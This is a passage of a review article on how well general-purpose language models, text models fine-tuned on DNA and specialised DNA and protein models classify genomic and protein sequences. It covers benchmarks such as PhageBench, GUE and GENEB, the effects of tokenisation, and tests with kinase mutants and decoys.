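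The percentages describe what Gemini wrote, which may not be how it reached its answers. Long and colleagues also didn't sort the correct answers this way. If Gemini relies on composition just as often when it is right, composition is its usual method, which works on some tasks and fails on others.

Similarly, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Tool-Augmented On-Policy Distillation for LLM Domain Adaptation in Sequence-Based Omics Tasks* that models treated a GC-rich stretch or a short motif as proof of function and asserted states such as open chromatin without evidence. On protein questions, some models justified their answers with results from database searches they could not run.

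### Recognising viruses that infect bacteria

A second test from the same laboratory uses much longer inputs. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria, and biologists who sequence soil or seawater have to pick phage genomes out of a mixture of DNA from many organisms. Hou, Long and colleagues (2026), in *PhageBench*, turned that work into 5,600 multiple-choice questions with sequences of 500 to 50,000 letters, and gave them to eight models. Four of the five tasks ask a model to recognise what kind of sequence it has:

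| Task | Guessing | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Other five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phage or not | 50% | 70.8% | 70.8% | 57.9% | 50–57% |
| Which bacteria the phage infects | 25% | 62.5% | 35.3% | 44.2% | 28–41% |
| Pure phage, or mixed with host DNA | 50% | 58.8% | 54.2% | 51.8% | 47–53% |
| Virulent or temperate | 50% | 57.4% | 51.5% | 50.0% | 48–55% |

Gemini 3 Flash told phages from other DNA with 70.8% accuracy, but it leaned strongly towards answering "phage". It recognised 99% of the real phages. Since half of the questions were about phages, it must have got only about 43% of the others right, so it answered "phage" nearly four times out of five. It labelled 69% of protozoan sequences correctly but only 10% of plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that bacteria carry and that resemble phages in composition. Hou and colleagues describe this as genuine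 pattern recognition that fails on close mimics. The model evidently separates bacterial-looking DNA from the rest, but a user trying to pick out phages from a sample full of plasmids would get most of the plasmids as well.

Gemini's result on hosts is the best in the set. A phage's DNA composition tends to resemble its host's, and in one correct answer Gemini estimated a GC content of 60% to 65% and linked it to *Pseudomonas*, whose genomes are GC-rich. Gemini may also have recalled some hosts from training. The genomes come from a public reference database that records each virus's host, and Hou and colleagues say they can't rule out that the genomes were in the models' training data.

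The models scored close to chance on phage lifestyle. A temperate phage can insert its DNA into the host's genome and lie dormant, while a virulent one always kills the cell. The difference often depends on a single gene, for the enzyme integrase, in a genome of tens of thousands of letters. In one case, Gemini correctly identified integrase as the gene to look for, reported that repeated scans had found none, and concluded that the phage was virulent, but the database annotation lists an integrase gene in that sequence. In another case, the model misidentified a temperate phage as phiX174, a well-known virulent one, and reasoned correctly from that mistake.

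These failures resemble the invented motifs in *GenomeQA*, and Hou and colleagues reach the same conclusion, that the models have the biological knowledge but can't reliably connect it to the letters in the sequence. They suspect the tokenisers are the cause and suggest that putting a space between letters might help.

### Does it help to reason first?

Both groups switched off the reasoning that models write before they answer, and compared the scores:

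| Model | Test | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | *GenomeQA*, yes or no | 58.0% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | *GenomeQA*, four-way | 44.0% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | *GenomeQA*, yes or no | 54.6% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | *GenomeQA*, four-way | 40.8% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | *PhageBench*, all five tasks | 47.2% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | *PhageBench*, all five tasks | 40.3% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | *PhageBench*, all five tasks | 55.9% | 56.3% |

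Reasoning raised scores by 2 to 8 points in most cases. The biggest gain came on four-way questions, where a model can compare the options one by one. Reasoning made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which was slightly better at naming hosts without it (64.6% against 62.5%). If the model recognises a host from overall composition, reasoning has little to add. Asking three models without a reasoning mode to think step by step changed their *PhageBench* averages by at most about one point.

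### How far behind are chatbots, and are the scores out of date?

Neither *GenomeQA* nor *PhageBench* included a specialised model, so neither measures the gap between general-purpose and specialised models. For splice sites, the gap is probably large. Long and colleagues took their splice data from a collection that developers of DNA models use to test their own work, and *D3LM* (2026) reports that two fine-tuned DNA models scored between 0.92 and 0.96 out of 1 there. But those models had labelled training examples and answered a different kind of question. On *PhageBench*, a comparison with specialised models would be partly circular, because the lifestyle labels come from a database annotated by bioinformatics programs.

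Two other studies tested both kinds of model on the same items. *Biological Reasoning-Informed Regression for Interpretable Regulatory DNA Activity Prediction* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 with Enformer, a network that predicts gene activity from DNA, on pairs of 200-letter enhancers. When the task was to tell which enhancer was active in liver cells and which in blood cells, GPT-5.2 was right 49% of the time and Enformer 68%. When the task was to pick the more active of two enhancers in the same cell type, GPT-5.2 scored 38% and Enformer 94%. Unless the number of pairs was small, a score that far below 50% suggests that GPT-5.2 was applying a rule that tended to pick the less active enhancer.

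Duan and colleagues then added to the prompt a list of the motifs that a standard search program had found, together with the GC content. Accuracy on the second task rose from 38% to 74%. This is the most direct evidence that the lack of a motif detector, and not only poor reasoning, limits chatbots on raw DNA. The test doesn't completely isolate the effect of motif detection, since the list also included the protein that binds each motif. Even with this help, GPT-5.2 scored 20 points below Enformer.

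Ying and colleagues tested 17 models on their own benchmark, OmicsBench, which includes 632 yes-or-no questions about DNA. The table gives the Matthews correlation. With around 200 questions per task, random guessing would usually score between −0.14 and 0.14.

| Model | Type | Epigenetic marks | Promoters | Binding sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatNT | DNA encoder joined to a language model | 0.869 | 0.408 | 0.125 |
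| Intern-S1-Pro | Language model for science | 0.206 | 0.479 | 0.440 |
| SciReasoner | Language model for science | 0.297 | 0.313 | 0.444 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General-purpose | 0.036 | 0.286 | 0.125 |
| Grok 4 | General-purpose | −0.035 | 0.307 | 0.021 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General-purpose | −0.102 | 0.166 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.2 | General-purpose | 0.144 | 0.160 | −0.008 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | General-purpose | 0.074 | 0.173 | 0.123 |

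The general-purpose models picked up some signal on promoters, as they did in *GenomeQA*, but almost none on the other two tasks. A model trained on scientific data came first on each task, but training on DNA doesn't guarantee a good result on every task. ChatNT's correlation on epigenetic marks (a group that includes histone marks) corresponds to about 93% accuracy, but it only matched Claude on binding sites.

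The way Ying and colleagues chose their questions complicates the comparison. They kept only questions that a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent with search tools and databases had answered correctly, and then had experts review them. This removes mislabelled items but favours sequences whose function can be recognised from known motifs or related sequences. They say they can't exclude overlap between the questions and the models' training data, which might partly explain ChatNT's exceptional score.

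Apart from the Qwen3.5 family, the general-purpose models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the studies includes GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. The scores may understate what newer models can do. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (Mungall and Joachimiak, November 2026) found that Fable 5.2 and two other recent models far outperformed an older Claude at reading proteins, though it did not test DNA.

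## Does fine-tuning a language model on DNA match specialised models?

Fine-tuning gives a model thousands of labelled examples of the classes it must predict, which the chatbots in the last section lacked. Text models fine-tuned this way have come close to DNA models on several standard tasks and beaten them on some. It is much less clear that their training on text helped, because small convolutional networks that start from random weights reach similar scores.

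### Lingo: a text model with a small adapter

Zhan, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient and Scalable Fine-Tune of Language Models for Genome Understanding*, adapted the 125- and 350-million-parameter versions of OPT, Meta's family of open text models. Their method, Lingo, adds a few words before and after each DNA sequence. For promoters, the input starts with "Domain: DNA Promoter", continues with the sequence and ends with "Annotation:". A classification layer then predicts the label.

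Lingo freezes the original weights and learns a low-rank correction, much as LoRA does, in the form $W' = W + P\Lambda Q$. The diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds a strength for each component of the correction. At regular intervals, Lingo ranks the components by how strongly they affect the training error and switches off the weakest. It makes some of these choices at random, so a component that looked useless earlier can return. Training adjusts 1.0 million parameters in the smaller model and 6.2 million in the larger, less than 2% of the total.

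The main tests use datasets from GUE, a collection of 28 DNA classification tasks. The table shows the average AUC (area under the ROC curve) over three promoter datasets and the average Matthews correlation over ten datasets of histone marks in yeast.

| Model | Weights trained | Promoters, AUC | Yeast histone marks, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNABERT-2 (117 million parameters) | All | 0.887 | 0.560 |
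| Nucleotide Transformer (500 million) | All | 0.947 | 0.473 |
| OPT-350M | All | 0.894 | 0.527 |
| OPT-350M | Lingo adapter | 0.943 | 0.484 |

These are good scores for a text model, but they are weaker than Zhan and colleagues' summary implies. They say there that OPT-350M with Lingo matches or beats full fine-tuning on every dataset, but in their detailed results it is behind on eight of the ten yeast datasets. They also count it among the top two models on nine of the ten, but they compared only three models, so this means it beat just one. Fully fine-tuned DNABERT-2 scored higher on all ten.

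Adding words around the sequence raised the average correlation on the yeast tasks by 0.022 for the smaller OPT model and 0.026 for the larger. This gain is small but fairly consistent. The wording is the same for every sequence in a dataset, so it can help distinguish sequences only by changing how the network processes them all.

Zhan and colleagues did not test a convolutional network or an OPT model with random weights. Their results therefore show that a text model can learn these tasks, but not that it learns them because it was pretrained on text.

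### L2G: a language model behind a convolutional network

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *L2G*, did include a random-weight control. Their system places a convolutional network in front of RoBERTa, a text model from 2019, and trains in three stages:

1. A search program trains two kinds of convolutional network on the labelled DNA for one pass each and keeps the better one. It then chooses the length and spacing of the detectors in each layer.
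2. The program trains this front end to predict the labels and, at the same time, to produce vectors that resemble RoBERTa's vectors for English text.
3. It fine-tunes the front end, RoBERTa and the output layer together on the labels.

The second stage minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathrm{MMD}(h_{\text{text}}, h_{\text{DNA}}) + \beta\,\ell(y, \hat{y})$$

where $\ell$ is the usual error on the labels and MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how differently two sets of vectors are distributed. Zheng and colleagues had blamed a mismatch of this kind for the failure of time-series systems built on language models, so L2G is a direct attempt at a cure.

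Cheng and colleagues compared L2G with six fine-tuned DNA models on the 18 tasks of the Nucleotide Transformer benchmark. L2G came first on ten tasks and second on six, and had the highest average. The largest DNA model, with 2.5 billion parameters, led on promoters and splice sites. On a second collection of eight tasks, L2G came first on five and was slightly behind HyenaDNA on the other three.

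On three tasks, Cheng and colleagues replaced RoBERTa's pretrained weights with random ones, and the pretrained version did better on all three. This is the best evidence in these studies that text pretraining helps with DNA, though it covers only three of the 18 tasks. L2G beat DASHA, a supervised pipeline with no pretraining, on 11 of 18 tasks and had a better average. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about half the time.

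When Cheng and colleagues ran an older method that aligns DNA with text before fine-tuning, a closer match between the two often didn't improve the final score, and training the front end for longer could make the score worse. They suspect that the DNA vectors lose information about the classes as they become more like text. In L2G, adding the alignment term only late in the second stage worked best.

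### Training on sentence pairs, testing on genes

Cells translate genes into proteins three letters at a time, with each triplet standing for one amino acid or a stop signal. Without using labelled DNA, Liang (2025) tested in *Find Central Dogma Again* whether a model that had learned only to judge whether two sentences mean the same could also judge whether a DNA sequence and a protein match.

Liang trained a model with the design of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on text in seven languages and raw DNA and protein sequences. He then fine-tuned it on pairs of English sentences and tested whether it could identify matching pairs of DNA and protein. Its accuracy was 0.73 on a test where some of the false pairs contained an altered or shuffled version of the right protein, and 0.76 on an easier test where the false pairs contained unrelated proteins. The original GPT-2, fine-tuned on the same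 sentences, scored 0.57 and 0.55 on these tests. Training directly on labelled DNA–protein pairs gave 0.94 and 0.99.

Liang repeated the fine-tuning with many random seeds, and the transfer scores come from the best runs. Accuracy passed 0.70 in only 1% of runs on the harder test and 9% on the easier one, and most runs did little better than guessing. The best score, 0.81 after training on Chinese and Korean sentence pairs, is also the highest of 100 runs. The two headline figures come from different pretrained models. One scored 0.73 and 0.71 on the two tests, and the other scored 0.67 and 0.76.

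Liang also tested pretrained models with a random output layer and no sentence training. The best of 100 seeds reached 0.69. Much of the apparent transfer could therefore come from picking a good seed after seeing the test results, and the sentence training may add only a few points.

Directly trained models didn't learn the genetic code either. The model that scored 0.94 on the harder test scored 0.54 on the easier one, and the one that scored 0.99 on the easier test scored 0.54 on the harder one. A model that could translate triplets would pass both. Each model probably learned what set the false pairs apart in its own dataset.

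### What does pretraining on DNA contribute?

If text pretraining adds little, DNA pretraining might add more. Karpinsky, Mozziconacci and Delcey tested this on all 28 GUE datasets in *DNA Language Models* (June 2026). They compared DNABERT-2, a transformer, with two convolutional networks: U-Net, a medical imaging design that shrinks the sequence and expands it again, and ConvNova, a DNA network that Bo, Mao and colleagues built from widely spaced detectors. In pretraining, the models predicted hidden pieces of DNA from a dataset of 32.5 billion letters covering 135 species. The table gives the average Matthews correlation.

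| Tasks | DNABERT-2, pretrained | DNABERT-2, from scratch | ConvNova, pretrained | ConvNova, from scratch | U-Net, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast histone marks (10) | 0.560 | 0.423 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.471 |
| Human binding sites (5) | 0.701 | 0.329 | 0.444 | 0.472 | 0.439 |
| Mouse binding sites (5) | 0.684 | 0.502 | 0.677 | 0.663 | 0.562 |
| Promoters (6) | 0.774 | 0.543 | 0.743 | 0.741 | 0.812 |
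| Splice sites (1) | 0.850 | 0.555 | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.848 |
| Coronavirus variants (1) | 0.710 | 0.679 | 0.687 | 0.679 | 0.650 |
| All 28 | 0.669 | 0.460 | 0.611 | 0.613 | 0.575 |

Pretraining raised the score of the transformer, DNABERT-2, by 0.21 but did not improve ConvNova's. Without pretraining, DNABERT-2 fell behind both convolutional networks on every family of tasks except coronavirus variants. This fits the usual account of architectural priors, in which a transformer has to learn from unlabelled DNA what is already built into a convolutional network.

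Pretrained DNABERT-2 still has the best overall average, but most of its advantage comes from the five human binding-site datasets. Without them, its lead over ConvNova trained from scratch shrinks from 0.056 to 0.018. Karpinsky and colleagues don't explain why pretraining matters so much on those datasets. Their yeast scores for pretrained DNABERT-2 match, after rounding, the published scores that Zhan and colleagues quote, so they may have run only the untrained version themselves. Differences in training could then account for part of the 0.21 gap.

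Patel, Singhal and colleagues (2024) used stronger baselines in *DART-Eval*. One task was to decide in which of five human cell lines a stretch of DNA is especially open. They tested six pretrained DNA models, both by training a small classifier on the frozen model's output and by fine-tuning with LoRA.

| Model | Parameters | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA | 6.6 million | 58.7% | 61.0% |
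| Caduceus | 7.7 million | 28.1% | 67.1% |
| DNABERT-2 | 117 million | 37.1% | 65.0% |
| GENA-LM | 336 million | 38.3% | 63.6% |
| Nucleotide Transformer | 500 million | 42.0% | 63.2% |
| Mistral-DNA | 1.6 billion | 32.9% | 40.2% |

A convolutional network trained from scratch scored 66.7%, almost the same as the best fine-tuned model. Mistral-DNA, which applies a chatbot's design to the human genome, was the largest model and performed by far the worst after fine-tuning.

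Pretrained models did better on the easier task of distinguishing regulatory DNA from shuffled copies with the same pairs of neighbouring letters. The Nucleotide Transformer reached 92.0% after fine-tuning, against 84.6% for a simple convolutional network. A stronger baseline might have closed this gap, since the simple network scored 47.4% on the cell-line task, 19 points below the better convolutional design.

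Patel and colleagues tested how well models predict which single-letter differences between people change how open the DNA is. ChromBPNet, a convolutional network trained from scratch, was clearly ahead, with AUCs of 0.772 and 0.892 on two datasets, against 0.650 and 0.697 for the best fine-tuned models. Yet some of those models had predicted the openness of whole sequences about as well as ChromBPNet, so good scores on whole sequences don't guarantee that a model responds correctly to a change of one letter.

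Pretraining taught the DNA models to recognise some motifs. Patel and colleagues inserted the motifs of 1,443 transcription factors into neutral sequences and checked whether each model rated the real motif as more likely than a shuffled one. Every model succeeded on many motifs and failed on others, and the successes and failures were largely the same across models. The researchers suspect that the models mainly learned motifs that are common across the genome, in which case the choice of training data would matter more than the design of the network.

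Tang, Somia and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the representational power of pre-trained DNA language models for regulatory genomics*, also found that the output of frozen models gave a classifier no substantial advantage over the plain DNA letters. Khan, Chlenski and Pe'er (2025), in *Hyperbolic Genome Embeddings*, used convolutional networks without pretraining. Their networks represent sequences in a curved space that suits tree-like data such as evolutionary descent. They beat ordinary versions of the same networks on 37 of 42 datasets and set new best scores on seven GUE datasets.

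### ConvNova against larger models

ConvNova's results depend on gating as well as wide spacing. Each of its blocks has two branches, one that computes features and one that computes a gate between 0 and 1 for every feature at every position. The block multiplies the two, so gates near 0 almost remove a stretch of DNA from the computation. Bo and colleagues suspect that this helps because much of a DNA sequence is irrelevant to its label. Replacing the gate with plain addition lowered the average correlation on ten histone tasks from 0.673 to 0.646.

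They fine-tuned a version with 1.7 million parameters on the Nucleotide Transformer benchmark. The first two rows of the table give the Matthews correlation, and the last two give the F1 score.

| Tasks | ConvNova (1.7 million) | Caduceus-Ph (1.9 million) | HyenaDNA (1.6 million) | DNABERT-2 (117 million) | Nucleotide Transformer (500 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histone marks (10) | 0.689 | 0.632 | 0.589 | 0.583 | 0.597 |
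| Enhancers (2) | 0.537 | 0.512 | 0.506 | 0.484 | 0.489 |
| Promoters (3) | 0.966 | 0.964 | 0.958 | 0.968 | 0.969 |
| Splice sites (3) | 0.964 | 0.939 | 0.954 | 0.952 | 0.982 |

ConvNova ranked first on all ten histone tasks and both enhancer tasks, with about 300 times fewer parameters than the Nucleotide Transformer. The table reports a shorter-reach version of ConvNova for the three histone tasks where that works better, but the standard version would also have ranked first on them.

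A larger ConvNova with 7.4 million parameters also scored highest at labelling each letter of a gene as coding, non-coding or a splice site. Its correlation was 0.55, against 0.52 for GENA-LM and 0.43 for DNABERT-2. The task comes from *BEND* (2023), a benchmark that freezes each pretrained model and trains a two-layer convolutional network on its output. Bo and colleagues normally fine-tune all of ConvNova's weights, so the comparison may favour their model.

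### How one extra base changes the tokens

Like most text models, DNABERT-2 groups letters into tokens using byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with A, C, G and T, finds the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in the training data, makes that pair a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. DNABERT-2 has 4,096 tokens, which make its input about five times shorter than the overlapping six-letter tokens of its predecessor.

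Suppose the merges, in order, were AA, AT, TG, GC, CA and AG. The tokeniser applies the first rule wherever it fits, from left to right, then the second, and so on:

| Sequence | Tokens |
|---|---|
| AAATGCAG | AA, AT, GC, AG |
| AAAATGCAG (one A added at the start) | AA, AA, TG, CA, G |

In the first sequence, the AA rule leaves a single A, which joins the T. In the second, it pairs all four As, so the T joins the G and every later boundary moves. TGCAG is therefore split into different tokens in the two sequences. Such a shift may end after a few tokens or continue much further. Patel and colleagues excluded models with byte-pair tokens from one of their tests of single-letter changes because changing one letter can alter the whole encoding.

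A convolution suffers from this directly, because its detectors look for fixed patterns in neighbouring inputs. Karpinsky and colleagues gave their convolutional networks byte-pair tokens in place of single letters:

| Tasks | ConvNova, letters | ConvNova, byte pairs | U-Net, letters | U-Net, byte pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice sites | 0.846 | 0.657 | 0.862 | 0.229 |
| Mouse binding sites | 0.677 | 0.476 | 0.590 | 0.238 |
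| Promoters | 0.743 | 0.559 | 0.817 | 0.471 |
| Yeast histone marks | 0.550 | 0.524 | 0.471 | 0.352 |
| Coronavirus variants | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.660 | 0.681 |
| All 28 datasets | 0.611 | 0.497 | 0.578 | 0.345 |

The loss was greatest on tasks where exact position matters. Byte pairs helped slightly on the virus task, which has the longest sequences. They also helped ConvNova on three of the ten histone marks.

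Text models, by contrast, do better with byte-pair tokens. Zhan and colleagues ran Lingo with GPT-2's byte-pair tokens and with one token per letter, and byte pairs gave a higher AUC on all three promoter datasets for both sizes of OPT, by 0.009 to 0.083. They attribute this to the extra context in longer tokens. The cause may instead be that OPT was trained on text split into byte pairs and had rarely seen long runs of single letters. Pretrained DNABERT-2 also matched the convolutional networks on splice sites despite its byte-pair tokens, so a transformer can evidently learn to cope with shifting token boundaries if it is trained on enough DNA.

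### Why the rankings change between benchmarks

On the ten yeast histone marks, ConvNova scored 0.106 higher than DNABERT-2 in Bo and colleagues' tests but 0.010 lower in Karpinsky and colleagues' tests. The marks have the same names in both benchmarks, so the difference must come from the choice of sequences, the training or both. U-Net's results are equally inconsistent. On splice sites, a U-shaped version of ConvNova scored 51 points lower than the original in Bo and colleagues' tests, but Karpinsky and colleagues' U-Net did as well as ConvNova in theirs.

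In *GENEB*, Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026) tested 40 DNA models in the same way on 100 tasks in 13 categories. They froze each model and trained a logistic regression on its output. The models' ranking still depended on the category. Enformer, for example, ranked in the middle overall but first on binding sites and enhancers.

An average can hide this, as two of their models show. GenomeOcean, a transformer, averaged 0.550 over the 13 categories, and eccDNAMamba, a state-space model, averaged 0.419. On open chromatin, however, eccDNAMamba scored higher, at 0.599 against 0.475. A benchmark in which open chromatin made up more than about 55% of the score would rank eccDNAMamba first of the two. Real benchmarks can be similarly lopsided, since histone marks make up 10 of the 18 tasks in the Nucleotide Transformer benchmark.

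Model size predicted performance moderately well in *GENEB*, with a rank correlation of 0.57 between the number of parameters and the average score. But in 25 pairs, the smaller model beat one at least five times its size. The benchmark doesn't measure how the models would rank after fine-tuning, and Patel and colleagues' results suggest that the order could change a great deal, since Caduceus ranked last of six models when frozen and first when fine-tuned.

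Careful tuning can also change a baseline's score. *GenomeHarness* (2026) describes an AI agent that searches for better ways to fine-tune two DNA models. The agent raised the test score in 47 of 52 combinations of model and task. Some of Lingo's success on promoters may be due to an untuned baseline. Zhan and colleagues report an AUC of 0.908 for DNABERT-2 on the dataset with all promoters, while Karpinsky and colleagues list a Matthews correlation of 0.87 for the same model and dataset. If the classes are balanced, that correlation means about 93% accuracy, and a model that accurate would normally have an AUC well above 0.908.

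### Architecture, pretraining data or tokens?

Zhan and colleagues and Karpinsky and colleagues both used the ten yeast datasets from GUE, so their results give a rough comparison of text, DNA and no pretraining. All of these models had every weight trained on the labels:

| Model | Pretrained on | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| DNABERT-2 (117 million parameters) | Nothing | 0.423 |
| OPT-125M | Text | 0.482 |
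| OPT-350M | Text | 0.527 |
| ConvNova (up to 27 million) | Nothing | 0.550 |
| DNABERT-2 (117 million) | DNA | 0.560 |

Among models of about the same size, OPT, which was pretrained on text, scores between a transformer with no pretraining and DNABERT-2, which was pretrained on DNA. Pretraining on text may therefore help, but OPT and DNABERT-2 also differ in design, tokens and training recipe, and these studies include no OPT model trained from random weights. A small convolutional network with no pretraining reaches nearly the same score as DNABERT-2.

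Tokenisation seems to account for much of the disadvantage of a transformer without pretraining. Over all 28 datasets, ConvNova scored 0.611 with single letters and 0.497 with byte pairs, while DNABERT-2 without pretraining scored 0.460. By this comparison, byte pairs lower the score by 0.11 and the transformer architecture lowers it by only 0.04. U-Net gives a different answer, because it scored 0.345 with byte pairs, well below the transformer. The results don't include a transformer trained from scratch on single letters, which would separate the effects of tokenisation and architecture. In *GENEB*, where all the models were pretrained, 11 matched pairs showed no consistent advantage for any kind of token.

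Pretraining data matters most when it lacks biology relevant to the task. In *GENEB*, two models pretrained on a broad mix of species outscored a similar model pretrained mainly on microbes by 0.084 on average and by 0.222 on splice sites. The splice-site gap is unsurprising because bacterial genes rarely contain introns. Adding other species to human pretraining data raised the score by only 0.018.

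The newest specialised models also train on measurements of what DNA does. InstaDeep's *Modelling the Genome with NTv3* (2026) describes a model trained first on more than eight trillion letters of DNA and then on about 16,000 tracks of functional data. The text models in these studies are OPT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, all from 2022 or earlier and with at most 350 million parameters. Cheng and colleagues note that they didn't test whether larger text models would do better on DNA.

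## Can current language models classify proteins from sequence alone?

In tests from November 2026, the newest general-purpose models could often name a protein's family from its amino-acid sequence and notice when one important amino acid had changed. An older Claude model mostly could not. The models partly rely on recall of well-known proteins, so the tests need controls that separate remembering a protein from reading its sequence.

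A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, each written as one letter. Biologists call an amino acid within a chain a residue. Many proteins are enzymes, which speed up chemical reactions, usually through a handful of catalytic residues. Annotation means attaching labels to a sequence, such as its family or its activity. Curators often copy a label from a similar protein, which causes errors when an enzyme has kept its family's overall sequence and shape but lost its activity. By one estimate, such "dead" enzymes make up 5% to 10% of the proteins in enzyme families, and a classifier that recognises only the family will mislabel all of them.

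Mungall and Joachimiak, of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, designed their tests around this problem. They gave sequences to Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, the older Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and supplied no tools. However, they first called the Claude models through a command-line program that may have added context or tools to some questions. They then repeated the main enzyme test with a cleaner set-up, but the domain and structure results for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 come only from the original set-up.

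### Changing one amino acid

Most of the enzymes were kinases, which move a phosphate group from ATP to another molecule. A typical kinase needs a specific aspartate for the reaction and a specific lysine to hold the ATP. Mungall and Joachimiak made two altered copies of each of 20 active kinases, one with the aspartate changed to asparagine and the other with the lysine changed to methionine. They also changed one active-site residue to alanine in each of 20 other enzymes. The task was to identify which catalytic residues were present and which were missing or substituted, and to say whether the protein was active.

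Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Neon called all 20 intact kinases active and none of the 20 with a changed aspartate. The table shows how many of the 20 changed positions each model also identified.

| Change | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Neon | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinase, aspartate | 20 | 19 | 20 | 18 |
| Kinase, lysine | 20 | 13 | 16 | 1 |
| Other enzyme, active site | 17 | 15 | 11 | 2 |

A model that classified every altered sequence as inactive would seem to do well here. The researchers therefore made decoys with the same type of substitution in the same protein, but at a position with no known function. They ran this control only on the Claude models.

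| Sequences called active | Intact | Catalytic residue changed | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 38 of 38 | 3 of 58 | 58 of 58 |
| Opus 5.5 | 37 of 38 | 8 of 58 | 58 of 58 |
| Opus 4.6 (low effort) | 34 of 38 | 45 of 58 | 50 of 58 |

Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 evidently responded to the position of the change. Opus 4.6 barely separated the three groups, calling 89% of intact enzymes, 78% of catalytic mutants and 86% of decoys active. It ran at low effort, a setting that limits how much a model reasons before answering, and effort matters for at least one kind of mutant. Without the decoys, Opus 4.6 called 18 of the 20 aspartate mutants active at low effort and only 2 at high effort. For the lysine mutants, the count fell only from 18 to 17.

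The altered sequences were new, so a model couldn't repeat a stored label. It may have remembered the original enzyme and which of its residues matter, but it still had to find the difference in the input. In one kinase from the parasite *Toxoplasma*, Fable 5.2 noted that a motif that normally reads HRD now read HGN, and concluded that the protein had lost its activity. Gemini 3 Pro often failed at this kind of letter-by-letter check on DNA, and sometimes cited motifs that weren't there. Splitting text into tokens evidently doesn't prevent such a check in every model, though nobody has run these four models on the DNA tests.

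Mungall and Joachimiak assumed that the mutants were inactive and the decoys harmless, without testing either in a laboratory. The decoys also avoided other conserved positions, which stay nearly the same across a protein family. A model could therefore pass the control by flagging any unusual amino acid at a conserved position, without identifying which residues are catalytic. Changing conserved residues that have no catalytic role would test whether a model was doing this.

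### Proteins whose names already contain the answer

The same study included 20 kinase-like proteins that Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database, names as inactive. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Neon called 18, 18 and 19 of them inactive. But in 17, 17 and 19 of those answers, the protein name that the model gave included "inactive" or "pseudokinase". The models had probably recognised the database entry and recalled the label with it, so this set is almost no use for testing whether they can classify proteins from sequence alone.

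Recall also reproduces the database's mistakes. Two of the 20, from the plant *Arabidopsis*, gained phosphate groups when researchers incubated them with ATP in a test tube, which suggests they are working kinases. All four models called both inactive.

The worm protein kin-32 shows the opposite problem. Swiss-Prot lists it as inactive because it showed no measurable activity when researchers produced it in mouse cells. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Neon all classified it as active, correctly citing four intact motifs in its sequence. A classifier that looks only for missing catalytic residues can't identify a protein like this as inactive. However, kin-32 may work in the worm and not have been switched on in the mouse cells.

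### Confident errors

The models' wrong answers were worded as confidently as their right ones, so users can't tell from the wording which answers to check. Mungall and Joachimiak found two recurring patterns among the mutants that the models wrongly classified as active.

Sometimes the model mistook a neighbouring residue of the same type for the catalytic one. When the researchers changed the glutamate at position 318 of one enzyme, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 named the glutamate at 317 as catalytic and called the enzyme active, although Fable 5.2 had correctly named 318 in the intact version. In other cases the model noticed the substitution but argued that the enzyme would still work. For a kinase whose catalytic lysine had been replaced, Fable 5.2 proposed that a nearby lysine would take over. This happens naturally in the human kinase WNK1, but here the researchers had replaced the lysine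 in an ordinary active kinase.

Two of the models' apparent errors may be errors in the database. For the bacterial enzyme YrfG, the database lists the key aspartate at position 9, while Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Neon all place it at 16. Mungall and Joachimiak aligned YrfG with 11 relatives. Laboratory evidence identifies the catalytic residue in seven of them, and in all seven it aligns with position 16. Predicted structures also place position 16 next to the enzyme's magnesium ion and position 9 far away. The second case, a yeast enzyme, is less clear because the two candidate positions are adjacent. With these two proteins excluded, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each classified only 1 of 18 mutants of the non-kinase enzymes as active, and Neon classified 6 as active.

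### Naming a protein's domains

A domain is a part of a protein that folds as a unit and recurs in many proteins. Pfam, a database of domain families, gives each family an identifier. The models had to name the Pfam domains in 45 bacterial and archaeal proteins, and in 15 more from obscure families of unknown function. They also received a shuffled copy of each protein, which has the same amino acids in random order and should contain no domain.

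| | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Neon | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proteins with a correct family named (of 45) | 39 | 35 | 20 | 7 |
| Obscure proteins with the correct family named (of 15) | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted domains that were correct | 62 of 70 | 45 of 51 | 23 of 28 | 9 of 40 |
| Shuffled proteins given a domain (of 60) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |

Neon named fewer domains than the two newer Claude models but was usually right when it did. Opus 4.6 assigned a domain to almost half of the shuffled proteins. In an earlier run, which the researchers recorded as low effort, it assigned one to only 5 of 60 shuffled proteins and named a correct family for 5 of the 45 ordinary proteins. More reasoning seems to have produced many more invented domains and hardly any more correct ones, although the two runs also used different versions of the calling program.

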